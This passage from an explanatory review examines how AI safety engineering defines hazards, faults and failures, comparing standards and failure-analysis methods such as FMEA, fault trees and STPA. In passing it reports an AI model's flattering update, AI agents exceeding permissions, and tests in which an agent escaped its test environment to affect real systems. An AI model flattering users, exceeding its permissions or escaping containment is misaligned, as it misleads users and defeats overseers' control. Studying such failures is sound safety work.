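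The OECD's terms describe events, which suits people who collect reports because events can be dated and counted. For the warehouse, with its five failures to brake and 0.5 injuries a year, an OECD-style register would contain about 0.5 incidents and 4.5 hazards a year. A register based on Guide 51 would contain one hazard, the moving vehicle, for as long as the vehicle was in use, so comparing the two totals would be meaningless.

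### Capabilities and life-cycle problems

People who assess the most advanced AI often look for hazards in what a model can do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chances of rare accidents. It sorts the aspects of an AI system into four categories: capabilities; knowledge of particular fields; affordances, which are the inputs, settings and surroundings that enable the system to act; and the areas of life the system affects. Assessors use these aspects as an index to help them find hazards, but the aspects are not themselves the hazards.

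An assessor takes one aspect of an AI system, imagines it at the highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and considers what harm would become possible. If the aspect is knowledge of psychology, for example, she might list fraudulent messages that the AI tailors to each victim. She imagines the highest plausible level because today's tests may not reveal everything the system can do.

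Wisakanto and colleagues also distinguish hazards of incompetence from hazards of competence. A hazard of incompetence arises when a system fails at something useful, as when the detector misses a crouching worker. A hazard of competence arises when a system succeeds at something people do not want. Tool A would be an example if the company used to prefer men and the tool had learned to predict its past hiring decisions very accurately. It would then score very well when tested against those decisions. Wisakanto and colleagues consider hazards of competence harder to predict and expect them to cause greater harm.

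Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a capability score as a measure of risk. They argue that most published estimates of AI risk measure model capabilities, which are sources of risk and only proxies for a hazard. A high score for writing malicious code does not show who would use the model, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do. Those details belong in the scenarios that connect a hazard with harm.

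It can also be unclear whether a flaw in a model is a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses how developers can argue that frontier AI is safe, uses Guide 51's definitions. It calls goal misspecification, or giving a system the wrong goal, a well-established hazard, but then raises the possibility that this is true only if the system is superintelligent and scheming. Guide 51's wording suggests that goal misspecification can be a hazard in other systems too. A warehouse vehicle whose only goal is fast delivery could injure someone without being intelligent, although a chess program with the wrong goal would probably injure nobody.

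*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) defines AI hazards as the underlying causes of an AI system's inability to maintain its intended function. Of the definitions discussed here, this one places the hazard furthest from the injury. The paper's examples include biased training data, an unsuitable choice of model and overfitting, in which a model adapts so closely to its training examples that it does worse on new ones.

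They classify each hazard in three ways so that a team knows what to do about it. The life cycle stage, from scoping to maintenance, shows when to act. The mode shows how to act. Engineers can measure and treat overfitting with technical methods, but discrimination also requires social judgement, and a poor design decision may call for a written justification. The level shows who should act. A developer can usually deal with a software problem, but a problem that affects the whole application also needs experts from the field where it is used.

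This scheme is practical, but "hazard" is a confusing name for the problems it classifies. In dependability terms, most of them are faults or causes of faults. The warehouse engineers could remove an AI hazard by collecting images of crouching people, but the moving vehicle would still be a hazard under Guide 51. Schnitzer and colleagues quote Guide 51 and describe their own AI hazards as potential sources of harm, so readers could easily assume that AI hazards and Guide 51 hazards are the same kind of thing.

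Other terms would avoid the clash. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024), which presents a later method for driverless trains and other autonomous systems, calls AI-specific insufficiencies "AI safety concerns". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) prefers "risk source" for any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, including something a user fails to do. It expresses no strong opinion on the choice of term.

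The table applies five of these meanings to the two invented examples.

| What "hazard" means | In the warehouse | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Potential source of harm, from *AI Risk Management* | A vehicle moving near people | Scores that depend on an applicant's sex |
| State that leads to loss in the worst case, from *From Silos to Systems* | The vehicle is moving too fast to stop within the distance it can see | The tool is sending rejections that nobody reviews |
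| Event that could have caused harm, from *Name it to tame it* | The vehicle does not brake, but the worker jumps aside | The tool rejects qualified women, but a recruiter notices before the letters go out |
| Possible harm found through a capability, from Wisakanto and colleagues | The camera recognises workers well enough to time their breaks | The tool can infer an applicant's sex from the wording of a CV |
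| Life-cycle problem, from Schnitzer and colleagues | The plan for collecting images ignores posture | The training data comes from years when the company hired mostly men |

If a supplier reports that it has "removed two hazards", the buyer needs to know what the supplier means by "hazard". The supplier may have removed a dangerous machine from the aisle or corrected a data-collection plan, and these have very different effects on the people who work there.

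### Threats and vulnerabilities

Security engineers also use the terms **threat**, for a person, event or circumstance that could damage a system or its data, and **vulnerability**, for a weakness that an attacker could exploit. If the warehouse vehicle installs software updates without checking who sent them, the missing check is a vulnerability and a former employee with a grudge is a threat.

Sources differ on whether threats and vulnerabilities are also hazards. Khlaaf associates threats with events that affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and writes that threats can lead to hazards or be a type of hazard. The European drafts are stricter. A note in CEN's record-keeping draft classes threats and vulnerabilities to the AI system as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm.

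The missing check injures nobody by itself, so under this note it is probably not a hazard. It still raises the risk of injury, because a malicious update could disable the brakes. An analyst who works only from the list of hazards could overlook the check's absence.

A weakness that lets anyone on the network watch the camera's footage is harder to classify. Under the drafts, interference with a right is harm even if the person never learns of it, so merely watching the workers could be harm. The note leaves open whether the weakness is a source of that harm or the source is the person watching, so analysts could disagree.

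### When one word covers safety and security

English has separate words for "safety" and "security", but Chinese writers on computing have long translated both as *anquan*. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, or "Not All anquan Is the Same", argues that this makes risk reviews, requirements and standards harder to interpret. A vehicle with poor perception and a vehicle that an attacker can control remotely both have an "*anquan* risk", although the two problems require different experts and evidence.

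Zhao uses an idea from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to distinguish safety, which concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, from security, which concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. One accident can involve both, as when an attack on a train's control system makes its brakes fail.

One of Zhao's examples shows how the shared word could mislead reviewers. A carmaker claims that its automated vehicle is protected against every dangerous scenario the company has identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and changes a threshold in the vehicle's perception system. If the documents call this an *anquan* problem, reviewers might ask only whether the safety analysis covered enough scenarios, and not for an analysis of possible attackers or evidence that the signature check works.

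Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and translating security as *anbao*, a word that already refers to the protection of people and institutions. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors would explain the new term when they first use it.

Zhao considers three objections. The strongest is that *anquan* is fixed in laws, standards and textbooks, so Zhao proposes starting with new papers, courses and project documents. The second is that *anbao* may sound more like public protection than computing, but "firewall" and "sandbox" also came from outside the field. The third is that safety and security overlap too much to separate. Zhao replies that engineers need to distinguish them to study how one affects the other.

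The proposal is supported by examples and the titles of existing standards, but not by measurements of how often reviewers misunderstand *anquan*, so the size of the problem is unknown. Trying the new word would take little effort, but readers would meet both translations of "security" during a long transition. A bilingual team can avoid much of the ambiguity sooner by following another of Zhao's rules and putting the English word in brackets at first use.

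## Can a machine-learning model be faulty when nothing in it is broken?

In the warehouse example, we have so far treated the shortage of crouching images as the fault. But the hardware was intact, the code had no errors, and the detector computed exactly the function that its training produced. An engineer who examines it after the accident will find the same detector that passed its tests. Whether it was faulty depends on what it should have done, which developers of learned models have often not fully specified.

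### Correct service without a full specification

A failure is a departure from correct service, so identifying one requires knowing what correct service is. Engineers can specify this for a brake controller, but for a person detector they would have to define "person" in terms of pixels. Delseny and colleagues found a dictionary definition of "pedestrian" that covers only people on foot, which excludes wheelchair users. Changing the word to "person" solves that problem, but its definition leads to "human", which is no clearer. Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but Delseny and colleagues think it matters more in machine learning because the technique works best where the concept in the requirement is far removed from the data the machine receives.

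The choice of training data, together with the loss function that scores a model's mistakes during training, takes the place of a formal specification, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI (identical Indian edition published by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). Engineers therefore cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset is part of the specification and should be as correct and complete as any other part.

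If the training pictures are the specification and hardly any of them contain a crouching person, a detector that misses crouching people does not clearly depart from the specification. The specification itself has a gap, which training reproduced in the detector.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from the view that nobody can list the correct output for every input, except in trivial applications. Engineers can instead write a contract with assumptions about the inputs and guarantees about the outputs:

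∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the model's output M(i) must satisfy the guarantees G. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to be a guarantee. The engineers must state the distance at which the pedestrian must be detected, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many wrong classifications in a row can occur before the system does something unsafe.

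A single wrong output need not be a failure if the contract allows for some misses. Suppose the warehouse camera takes ten images a second and the contract requires at least one detection in any three consecutive images. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle moves 20 centimetres between images, so two misses in a row leave less distance for braking but stay within the contract, while a third violates it. If each image had an independent 5% chance of a miss, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 three-image sequences. But a worker who is hard to recognise in one image is usually in the same pose a tenth of a second later, so the true figure could be much closer to 5%.

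Nobody can check the contract on every possible input either. Burton therefore uses an acceptance criterion, a minimum probability that the guarantees hold when the assumptions do. Each input is weighted by how often it occurs in operation, so whether a model meets the criterion can depend on where it is used. Suppose a detector misses 1% of standing people and 5% of crouching people, and the criterion is that it must find at least 98% of people. In a warehouse where 1% of people crouch, it finds 98.96% and meets the criterion, but the same detector finds only 97.8% and misses it in a warehouse where goods are on low shelves and 30% of people crouch. Burton adds that nobody can perfectly describe the distribution of inputs in a setting as complex as road traffic, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

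### Six places to look for the fault

Investigators who still want to name a fault have several candidates, and each suggests a different repair. The details in the table are invented.

| Candidate | In the warehouse | Repair it suggests | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Few images of people crouching | Collect more and retrain | New images can alter other behaviour |
| Labels | Annotators marked some crouching workers as pallets | Correct the labels and retrain | A few wrong labels may have had no effect |
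| Objective | Training penalised a missed person no more than a false alarm | Penalise misses more heavily | The vehicle will brake more often for nobody |
| Architecture | The network shrinks each image so much that low figures disappear | Choose another network | The new network may miss other people |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training give "no person" for this image | Retrain, or reload an intact copy | Every output depends on the weights |
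| Deployment | The supplier tested in bright light, but the operator dimmed the lamps | Restore the light or restrict use | The supplier may have set the conditions too narrowly |

Learning theory helps to separate three of these. Delseny and colleagues describe an approximation error, which depends on the family of functions engineers choose; an estimation error, which arises because the training set is only a sample; and an optimisation error, which remains when training stops short of the best function available. These correspond roughly to the architecture, the data and the weights. Engineers cannot measure these errors directly because they do not know the ideal function, but they can experiment. If a different network finds the crouching workers after training on the same images, the architecture becomes a plausible fault. If changing the network does not help but training on new images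 does, the data becomes a plausible fault.

Changing the data can have side effects that replacing a cable does not. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 explains that examples added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against other risks, because all of them act on the same model. The warehouse engineers who add examples of crouching people must therefore test the model again on people who stand, walk and climb ladders.

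Naming the weights as the fault is the least informative choice, because any wrong answer from a neural network involves them. The label fits only when a memory fault has changed the weights since training. In that case something is broken, and reloading the original file fixes it.

Blaming the deployment moves responsibility from the supplier to the operator. Burton's contract guarantees nothing for inputs that violate its assumptions, so a wrong answer on such an input does not breach it. A supplier could abuse this by adding "workers stand upright" to the assumptions, which would put the accident outside the contract. To guard against this, Burton requires a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation, but leaves that argument for others to develop.

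### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Car makers can discuss such cases without first deciding what was faulty. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or other weakness in the developers' requirements, such as an incomplete rule for the distance to the car in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the short range of a sensor. Either kind leads to wrong behaviour only under a **triggering condition**, a specific circumstance in operation that sets it off.

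One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle on that occasion. In the warehouse, the insufficiency is the model's poor performance on crouching people, and the triggering condition could be the dark overalls against a dark pallet.

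This resembles a dormant fault and its activation in the dependability model, but under ISO's definition a weakness is a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves the system unable to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until engineers have established that it can do so, it is only a "potential" insufficiency. If the vehicle worked in a sealed aisle that nobody could enter, the detector would be just as weak at detecting crouching people, but that weakness would not be a functional insufficiency. An engineer therefore cannot establish an insufficiency by examining the model without its surroundings.

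Accidents can also require more than one insufficiency. ISO describes a highway assistant that steers the car while the driver supervises. Under one triggering condition, its perception leads to a wrong path. Under another, its monitoring camera does not detect that the driver has stopped paying attention. In ISO's simplified scenario, harm occurs only if both conditions arise and the driver is inattentive. An investigator who insists on a single fault would have to choose one of the two insufficiencies arbitrarily.

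ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps the two apart because they need different countermeasures. Under ISO 26262, engineers assume that the intended function is safe and deal with departures from it, whereas under ISO 21448 they examine whether the intended function is itself safe. This distinction divides work between two standards without settling whether a gap in training is a fault. It is still useful, because a team that looks only for departures from the intended function may close the warehouse investigation without finding anything, while a team that looks for insufficiencies could limit the vehicle's speed or close the aisle to people.

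The second team also has to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has reported, because a list of past accidents leaves out those that have not yet occurred. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies the standard to a vehicle's path planner, gives the overall goal as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones.

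### From cause to failure in Burton's model

Burton combines the vocabulary of ISO 21448 with the dependability chain. His model has six steps, shown here with the warehouse vehicle.

1. A *cause* lies in the training data or the model's architecture. The collection plan ignored posture, so the images contain few crouching people.
2. The cause produces an *insufficiency* in the trained model, which does not generalise well to people close to the floor.
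3. A *triggering condition* in the input exposes the insufficiency when the worker crouches in poor light.
4. The model produces an *erroneous output*, "no person".
5. *Post-processing* should catch or compensate for the error. It might compare the image with radar data, but here it does not catch the mistake.
6. The system takes an *unsafe action*, so the vehicle keeps moving. Burton reserves the word "failure" for this last stage, when an error gets past post-processing and can lead to an unsafe action.

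Faults in the computer that runs the model can also lead to wrong outputs, but Burton leaves those to established standards such as ISO 26262.

Engineers can intervene at the first two steps with better data or a different architecture, and at the fifth with checks during operation. A plausibility check can reject a reported pedestrian who appears from nowhere and vanishes a moment later. But a missed pedestrian leaves no report to check, so the system needs another source, such as radar. Burton warns that there may be no effective check for some missed detections. Engineers then have to reduce the misses through design, and may accept more false alarms in exchange because those are easier to filter out.

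Burton's paper presents a framework and uses it to analyse pedestrian detection, but it reports no experiment, so the links between the framework's steps are hypotheses until somebody tests them. Burton asks for both engineering judgement and statistical evidence that a given property of a model leads to unsafe actions. The paper also leaves each project to set the thresholds in the acceptance criterion.

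An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, often in ways that people cannot see. In 2019 researchers argued over whether such examples expose bugs in a model or features of its data. On the second view, the model relies on patterns that do predict the right answer in the training data, although no person would notice them. If so, the model has learned what the data contained, and any fault lies in an objective that never required it to use patterns people recognise.

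Later guidance addresses the problem without settling the dispute. TR 5469 calls susceptibility to adversarial inputs a weakness of the model. It reports that the same altered input often fools different architectures, as expected if the patterns come from shared data, although different networks may also share a weakness. One remedy it describes is adversarial training, in which engineers include altered examples in the training data. It also notes that two proposed defences, MagNet and Defense-GAN, have failed in some scenarios. Burton's analysis classifies the insufficiency as a lack of robustness, which is compatible with either side of the 2019 dispute.

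The vocabulary of ISO 21448 fits attacks less well, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. A patch of peeling paint that happens to confuse a detector could be a triggering condition. If a vandal makes the same patch on purpose, the case is probably a matter for security engineers, although the model has the same weakness.

### What the AI standards add

Burton urged that TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800, both then in preparation, refer to a causal model of safety. ISO published the second, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. In a draft from August 2024, ISO proposed a causal model of where functional insufficiencies in AI come from and used it to derive safety requirements and ways of reducing risk. On its page *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, the certification firm UL Solutions illustrates the causal chain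 with an animal missing from the training data.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that ISO 21448 does not. ISO 21448 concerns functions that rely on sensors and complex processing to understand a situation, so it excludes an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's state of charge, uses ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because the system has no complex sensors. Such a model can still overestimate the charge because it has learned too little.

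Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers continue to specify requirements after the product goes on sale. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that the document recommends deriving AI safety requirements from sources that include functional insufficiencies found in operation. After the warehouse accident, the supplier might therefore add a requirement to detect crouching people. The next miss could then be a clear failure of the detector, even though the first one arguably was not. Anyone comparing failure counts from before and after such a change needs to know which version of the requirements each count used.

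ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into targets that engineers can test on the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this has not been done for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under some conditions while the user stays ready to take over. If this is right, a specification is still missing, but for the vehicle instead of the model, and a team could follow the steps in ISO/PAS 8800 without ever learning how many misses are too many. ISO partly anticipates this objection, stating in the draft that the range of AI applications is too wide for detailed requirements. The document therefore concentrates on helping each project build its own safety argument.

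TR 5469 applies across industries and has a successor series, TS 22440. TR 5469 is blunter than the car standards and calls a model incorrect if its training data "does not cover important cases". The warehouse detector is therefore "incorrect" in one document and "insufficient" in another. This causes little trouble while engineers know that both words refer to the same gap in training, but a lawyer might reasonably read only "incorrect" as an admission of a defect.

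The terms may change again. The published ISO/PAS 8800 distinguishes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define terms for a new series, but its planned scope mentions only "AI errors". Unless the definitions restore the distinction, "AI error" could cover both a damaged memory chip and a gap in the training images.

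### Can a system meet its intent and still be unsafe?

Khlaaf argues that a system can do what people wanted and still be unsafe. *Value alignment* means designing AI so that its goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes it as a kind of system requirement, because requirements describe what a system must do to meet its stakeholders' needs, and those needs express human values. Safety, by contrast, concerns harm to the system's surroundings, which can come from what people intended the system to do.

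Her example is an automated car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this by cutting in front of somebody, so a separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if this would make another road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

One could reply that any sensible developer wants the car to reach the lane without endangering anyone, so a car that cuts in has not met the developer's intent. On this view, the first requirement did not fully state what people wanted, and ISO would call that an insufficiency of specification.

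Khlaaf considers the case where developers specify alignment so as to prevent harm. She answers that they still need risk assessments and additional oversight, because complex systems can cause harm that nobody foresaw while meeting well-meant specifications. Developers can include safety in their intent, including her limit of 2 metres per second squared, but Khlaaf has the stronger argument about method. Nobody could have derived that limit from the wish to turn left. Someone had to ask what the manoeuvre would do to other drivers. A developer who declares that the intent includes "no harm" has not yet done that work, and will find after every accident that the system missed its intent without having learned beforehand where to look for hazards.

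A case from April 2025 fits both positions. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The case supports Khlaaf if the intent was to give answers that users like, since the update may well have done that, but the reply holds if the intent was to give users honest help, which the update did not do. A company can want both, so the useful evidence is what OpenAI's staff had written down and tested before the release. Because people often enjoy flattery, a test of whether users like the answers could have favoured the update. The staff would have needed a separate test that treated flattery as a possible source of harm.

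## How does failure analysis separate modes, effects and causes?

Testers have to list flattery as something that could go wrong before they can write a separate test for it. Engineers have several methods for making such lists before an accident happens. One of the oldest is **failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, which *From Silos to Systems* dates to the 1940s.

An FMEA is a table with one row for each way a part or a step in a process can go wrong. The team starts with these small failures and works up to their effects. Deciding which column an event belongs in is harder than it looks, because the same event can be a cause in one row, a mode in another and an effect in a third.

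### Filling in the columns at two levels

The team first names an item and its function, since an item can only fail at something it is supposed to do. The team then records the failure mode, the effect, the cause and the existing controls (whatever already prevents the failure or would reveal it). Finally, it recommends an action.

The table does this twice for the invented warehouse vehicle, first with the detector as the item and then with the whole vehicle.

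| FMEA column | Model level: the detector | Vehicle level: the whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Report whether an image contains a person | Brake for anyone in the path |
| Failure mode | Misses a crouching worker | Does not brake |
| Effect | The vehicle does not brake | The vehicle hits the worker |
| Cause | Few crouching people in the training images | The detector misses a crouching worker |
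| Existing control | A test on 20 pictures of crouching workers | Trial runs with a mannequin |
| Recommended action | Add images and retrain | Lower the speed or add a second sensor |

Whether an event is a failure mode, an effect or a cause depends on the item being analysed. The missed detection is the detector's failure mode and the cause of the vehicle's failure. The failure to brake is an effect at the model level and a failure mode at the vehicle level. An FMEA row is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which item it describes.

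Car makers have tried to make the distinction between modes, effects and causes explicit. In 2019, two industry bodies, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, replaced their separate FMEA manuals with a joint handbook. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists the "focus element", the item the team is analysing, among the handbook's main changes. The team records the focus element's own failure as the mode, then looks one level up for the effect and one level down for the cause. These three entries form a failure chain.

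### How a flat list counts one path twice

Problems arise when someone copies both levels into a single list of failures without the links between them. The detector misses five crouching workers a year. If the brake also jams with a worker in the way once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, the vehicle fails to brake 5.2 times a year.

A flat list has three rows: 5 missed detections, 0.2 jammed brakes and 5.2 failures to brake. A manager who adds them up gets 10.4 failures, twice the true number, because each failure to brake appears once under its cause and once under its own name. If one failure in ten injures someone, the manager would expect 1.04 injuries a year instead of 0.52.

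The list also exaggerates improvements. If retraining halves the missed detections, the total falls from 10.4 to 5.4, so retraining seems to have prevented 5 failures a year when it actually prevented 2.5.

Deleting the row for the vehicle would correct the sum, but the team would have nowhere to attach a cause it discovers later, such as a wet floor. It is safer to keep all three rows, link each cause to the failure it produces, and add up the numbers at only one level.

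### The risk priority number

Most teams have more rows than they can deal with at once. The traditional way to rank them is the **risk priority number**, or RPN. The team gives each row three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Severity rates the effect, occurrence rates how often the cause arises, and detection rates the controls. In this example, "detection" refers to whether tests or inspections would reveal the problem before the product reaches a customer, not to how well the vehicle recognises people. PTC's *RPNs*, a page of software documentation, explains that 10 is always the worst score, meaning the most severe, the most frequent or the least detected.

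Even this convention varies. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the detection score as running from least to most likely to be detected, although it also states that a higher RPN means a higher risk. If a team used this reversed scale for two failures with severity 9 and occurrence 2, the one that its tests almost always catch would score 9 × 2 × 10 = 180, and the one that they almost never catch would score 9 × 2 × 1 = 18, so the team would work on the wrong failure first.

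A deeper weakness of the RPN is that very different failures can get the same number, even when everybody uses the scale correctly. Suppose the warehouse team gives "vehicle does not brake and crushes a leg" severity 9, occurrence 2 and detection 6, and gives "vehicle brakes for a shadow and delivers late" severity 3, occurrence 6 and detection 6. Both rows have an RPN of 108. Fifteen different combinations of scores produce 108, with severities from 2 to 9, and the 1,000 possible combinations give only 120 different products.

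Multiplying the scores isn't justified, because they are only ranks. A crushed leg may have three times the severity score of a late delivery without being three times as bad. No observation could show that an RPN of 108 was right, whereas an estimate of 0.5 injuries a year can be checked against the number that occur in the aisle.

Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure scored 10, 8 and 3 with one scored 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240, but the first can kill a customer, while the second causes minor annoyance. Practitioners knew about such ties, so the older approach required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. AIAG (2008) had already suggested that teams stop using the RPN as their main way of assessing risk.

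The AIAG and VDA handbook (2019) replaced the risk priority number with an **action priority**. The handbook sorts all 1,000 combinations of ratings into high, medium and low priority, using a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The crushed leg and the late delivery therefore no longer have to get the same ranking. According to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, when the priority is high, the team must either recommend a better control or document why the current ones are acceptable. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard, J1739.

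The table specifies how to combine the scores, but the team still has to choose them. If the team has only 20 test pictures of crouching workers, combining the scores more carefully won't make the occurrence score more reliable.

### Working back from the accident

In **fault tree analysis**, the analyst starts with one undesired event and works down to the combinations of events that could produce it. Two kinds of branching point, called gates, connect the events. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to produce the event above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

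For the warehouse, the top event might be "the vehicle hits a worker". This requires a worker in the path AND a vehicle that does not stop in time. The vehicle does not stop in time if the detector misses the worker, OR the brake jams, OR the worker steps out too close for any brake to help. The tree places the missed detection below the failure to stop, so its probability is counted only once, unlike in the flat list.

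A fault tree also shows how much a backup contributes, provided the analyst accounts for any dependence between the two failures. If the vehicle carries the laser scanner described earlier, an AND gate joins "camera misses the worker" and "scanner misses the worker". The analyst can multiply the two probabilities only if the misses are independent. If the scanner's beam passes over crouching workers, "worker is close to the floor" can cause both misses, so it belongs under both branches.

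A fault tree is limited to the causes of the event it starts from. An analyst who starts from a collision will not find the misuse of the camera's footage to time workers' breaks, because that harm needs its own tree.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, therefore combine the two methods. They propose that a clinic map its whole workflow, apply FMEA to each step, draw fault trees from failed outcomes, and then direct its quality checks at the largest risks. The approach comes from radiation treatment, where clinics already run very complex machines with many parts that can fail. Mercolli and colleagues point out that bad outcomes often come from the workflow rather than from technical failure. They illustrate the proposal with a generic example, so it is not yet clear how well the combination works in a clinic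 that uses machine learning.

### Unsafe commands when no part has failed

Nancy Leveson objected to treating accidents as chains of component failures and human errors. With Thomas, she developed system-theoretic process analysis (**STPA**), in which safety depends on how people, software and machines control one another. STPA has four steps, shown here with the vehicle that comes to a blind corner.

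1. *Define losses and hazards.* The loss is an injured worker. The hazard, in Leveson's sense of a dangerous system state, is a vehicle moving too fast to stop within the distance it can see. The analyst turns the hazard around to get a constraint: the vehicle must always be able to stop within that distance.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The warehouse manager sets a speed limit, and the vehicle's software commands the motor and brakes. Camera images and accident reports provide feedback.
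3. *Find unsafe control actions.* The analyst considers whether each command could be dangerous if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, or applied for too long or too short a time. Here, the software commands 2 metres per second while it can see only one metre ahead.
4. *Explain them with loss scenarios.* The manager may have set one limit for the whole building because nobody reports near misses to him.

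Every component works in this case, so a team that lists only broken parts would record nothing. With the braking figures used earlier, the vehicle needs 1.6 metres to stop from 2 metres per second but only about 0.9 metres from 1.4, so the constraint can become a lower speed limit at corners. A good FMEA team might still find the problem by treating "set the speed" as a step that can go wrong, but STPA leads an analyst to it directly.

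However, STPA gives the manager no probabilities. He would learn that both the corner and the crouching workers need attention, but not which is likely to lead to more injuries next year.

### Does FMEA suit AI?

Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault tree analysis do not suit AI-based systems. Engineers know what hardware should do, and they can measure how often it breaks at random and how long repairs take. Software failures are systematic, so a random failure rate would not help engineers find the design problem behind them. She also considers FMEA too narrow, because it targets defects in components while many AI harms emerge from the behaviour of a whole system. She recommends using such techniques only within a wider framework, and building on system-level frameworks such as the American military standard MIL-STD-882E.

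Her objection is most convincing for the occurrence score. A camera may break about once in 2,000 hours in any similar warehouse, but how often the detector misses someone depends on how many people crouch in that particular warehouse. A supplier therefore cannot set one occurrence score for every customer.

The objection is weaker for the other columns, because a mode, an effect and a cause do not have to be random. Manufacturers already use *process FMEA* for mistakes in production. In an example from Accendo Reliability, a shaft is badly hardened because the machine has the wrong electrical settings for that part number. The cause is systematic, since nothing has worn out and every shaft made with those settings could have the same defect. It still appears in an ordinary FMEA, with scores of 8, 3 and 7 and an RPN of 168.

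### Two FMEAs for machine learning

The automated-driving company Torc builds on process FMEA, applying it to the development of a model so that the team does not have to divide a neural network into parts. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and lists possible failures and remedies for each.

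Schmitt and colleagues' list would have helped the warehouse team. At the first step, an incomplete data request can lead to an incomplete training set, as happened when the planner ignored posture. At the tenth, an unrepresentative test set can give false confidence, as 20 pictures of crouching workers might. They suggest that a team use the template as a checklist and return to it after a failure in the field to find the step at which the problem was missed.

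But the template blurs the distinction FMEA is supposed to make. Schmitt and colleagues first describe "poor handling of missing values can introduce biases" as a potential failure, then enter it in the template as a cause of "insufficient data processing". The sentence contains both a cause and an effect, so it could reasonably go in either column. They also match their causes column to the effects column of an ordinary process FMEA, although their template has another column for effects on the larger system or the customer. Two teams could therefore easily fill in the template differently.

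Some remedies also fit their failures poorly. Tuning the model's settings is the suggested remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm, but this may only improve a model that is still unsuitable. The template also keeps the RPN. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work and present the method as one part of a larger safety case, so they do not claim that it covers everything Khlaaf finds missing.

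The AI-FMEA in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) goes beyond the development process and covers failures at four levels: technical components; the loop in which an AI agent plans, acts and checks its results; the agent's conduct, such as exceeding its permissions; and networks of agents and their governance. An *AI agent* here is a system that carries out tasks by operating software tools. The paper's table lists 12 failure modes with typical causes, warning signals and controls.

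This answers part of Khlaaf's complaint about components. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed, but an analyst who examines the connections between components can still write a row for the failure.

Using these levels can again lead to double counting. Pan and colleagues analyse security tests in which an agent found a way out of its test environment and affected real systems. They place the agent's discovery of the exit at the first level, its continued activity at the second, unauthorised effects at the third and weak oversight at the fourth. The levels are meant to complement each other, but a company that logged one failure at each level would count a single escape as four failures.

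The modes can also overlap. Invented premises are listed as one cause of "unsound reasoning", but unsupported generation, in which a model makes things up, is a separate mode with its own row. The same invented fact could therefore appear as a cause in one row and a failure in another.

The published table also has no column for effects and no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. These omissions are understandable in a general list, because an invented fact has very different effects in a children's story and in a prescription. A company would have to add the effects for its own product before it could use the table as an FMEA. Pan and colleagues illustrate their wider programme with three case studies, but these apply statistical models to driving records, a laboratory test and a simulation, so they do not test the FMEA table.

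### What happened when people tried the methods

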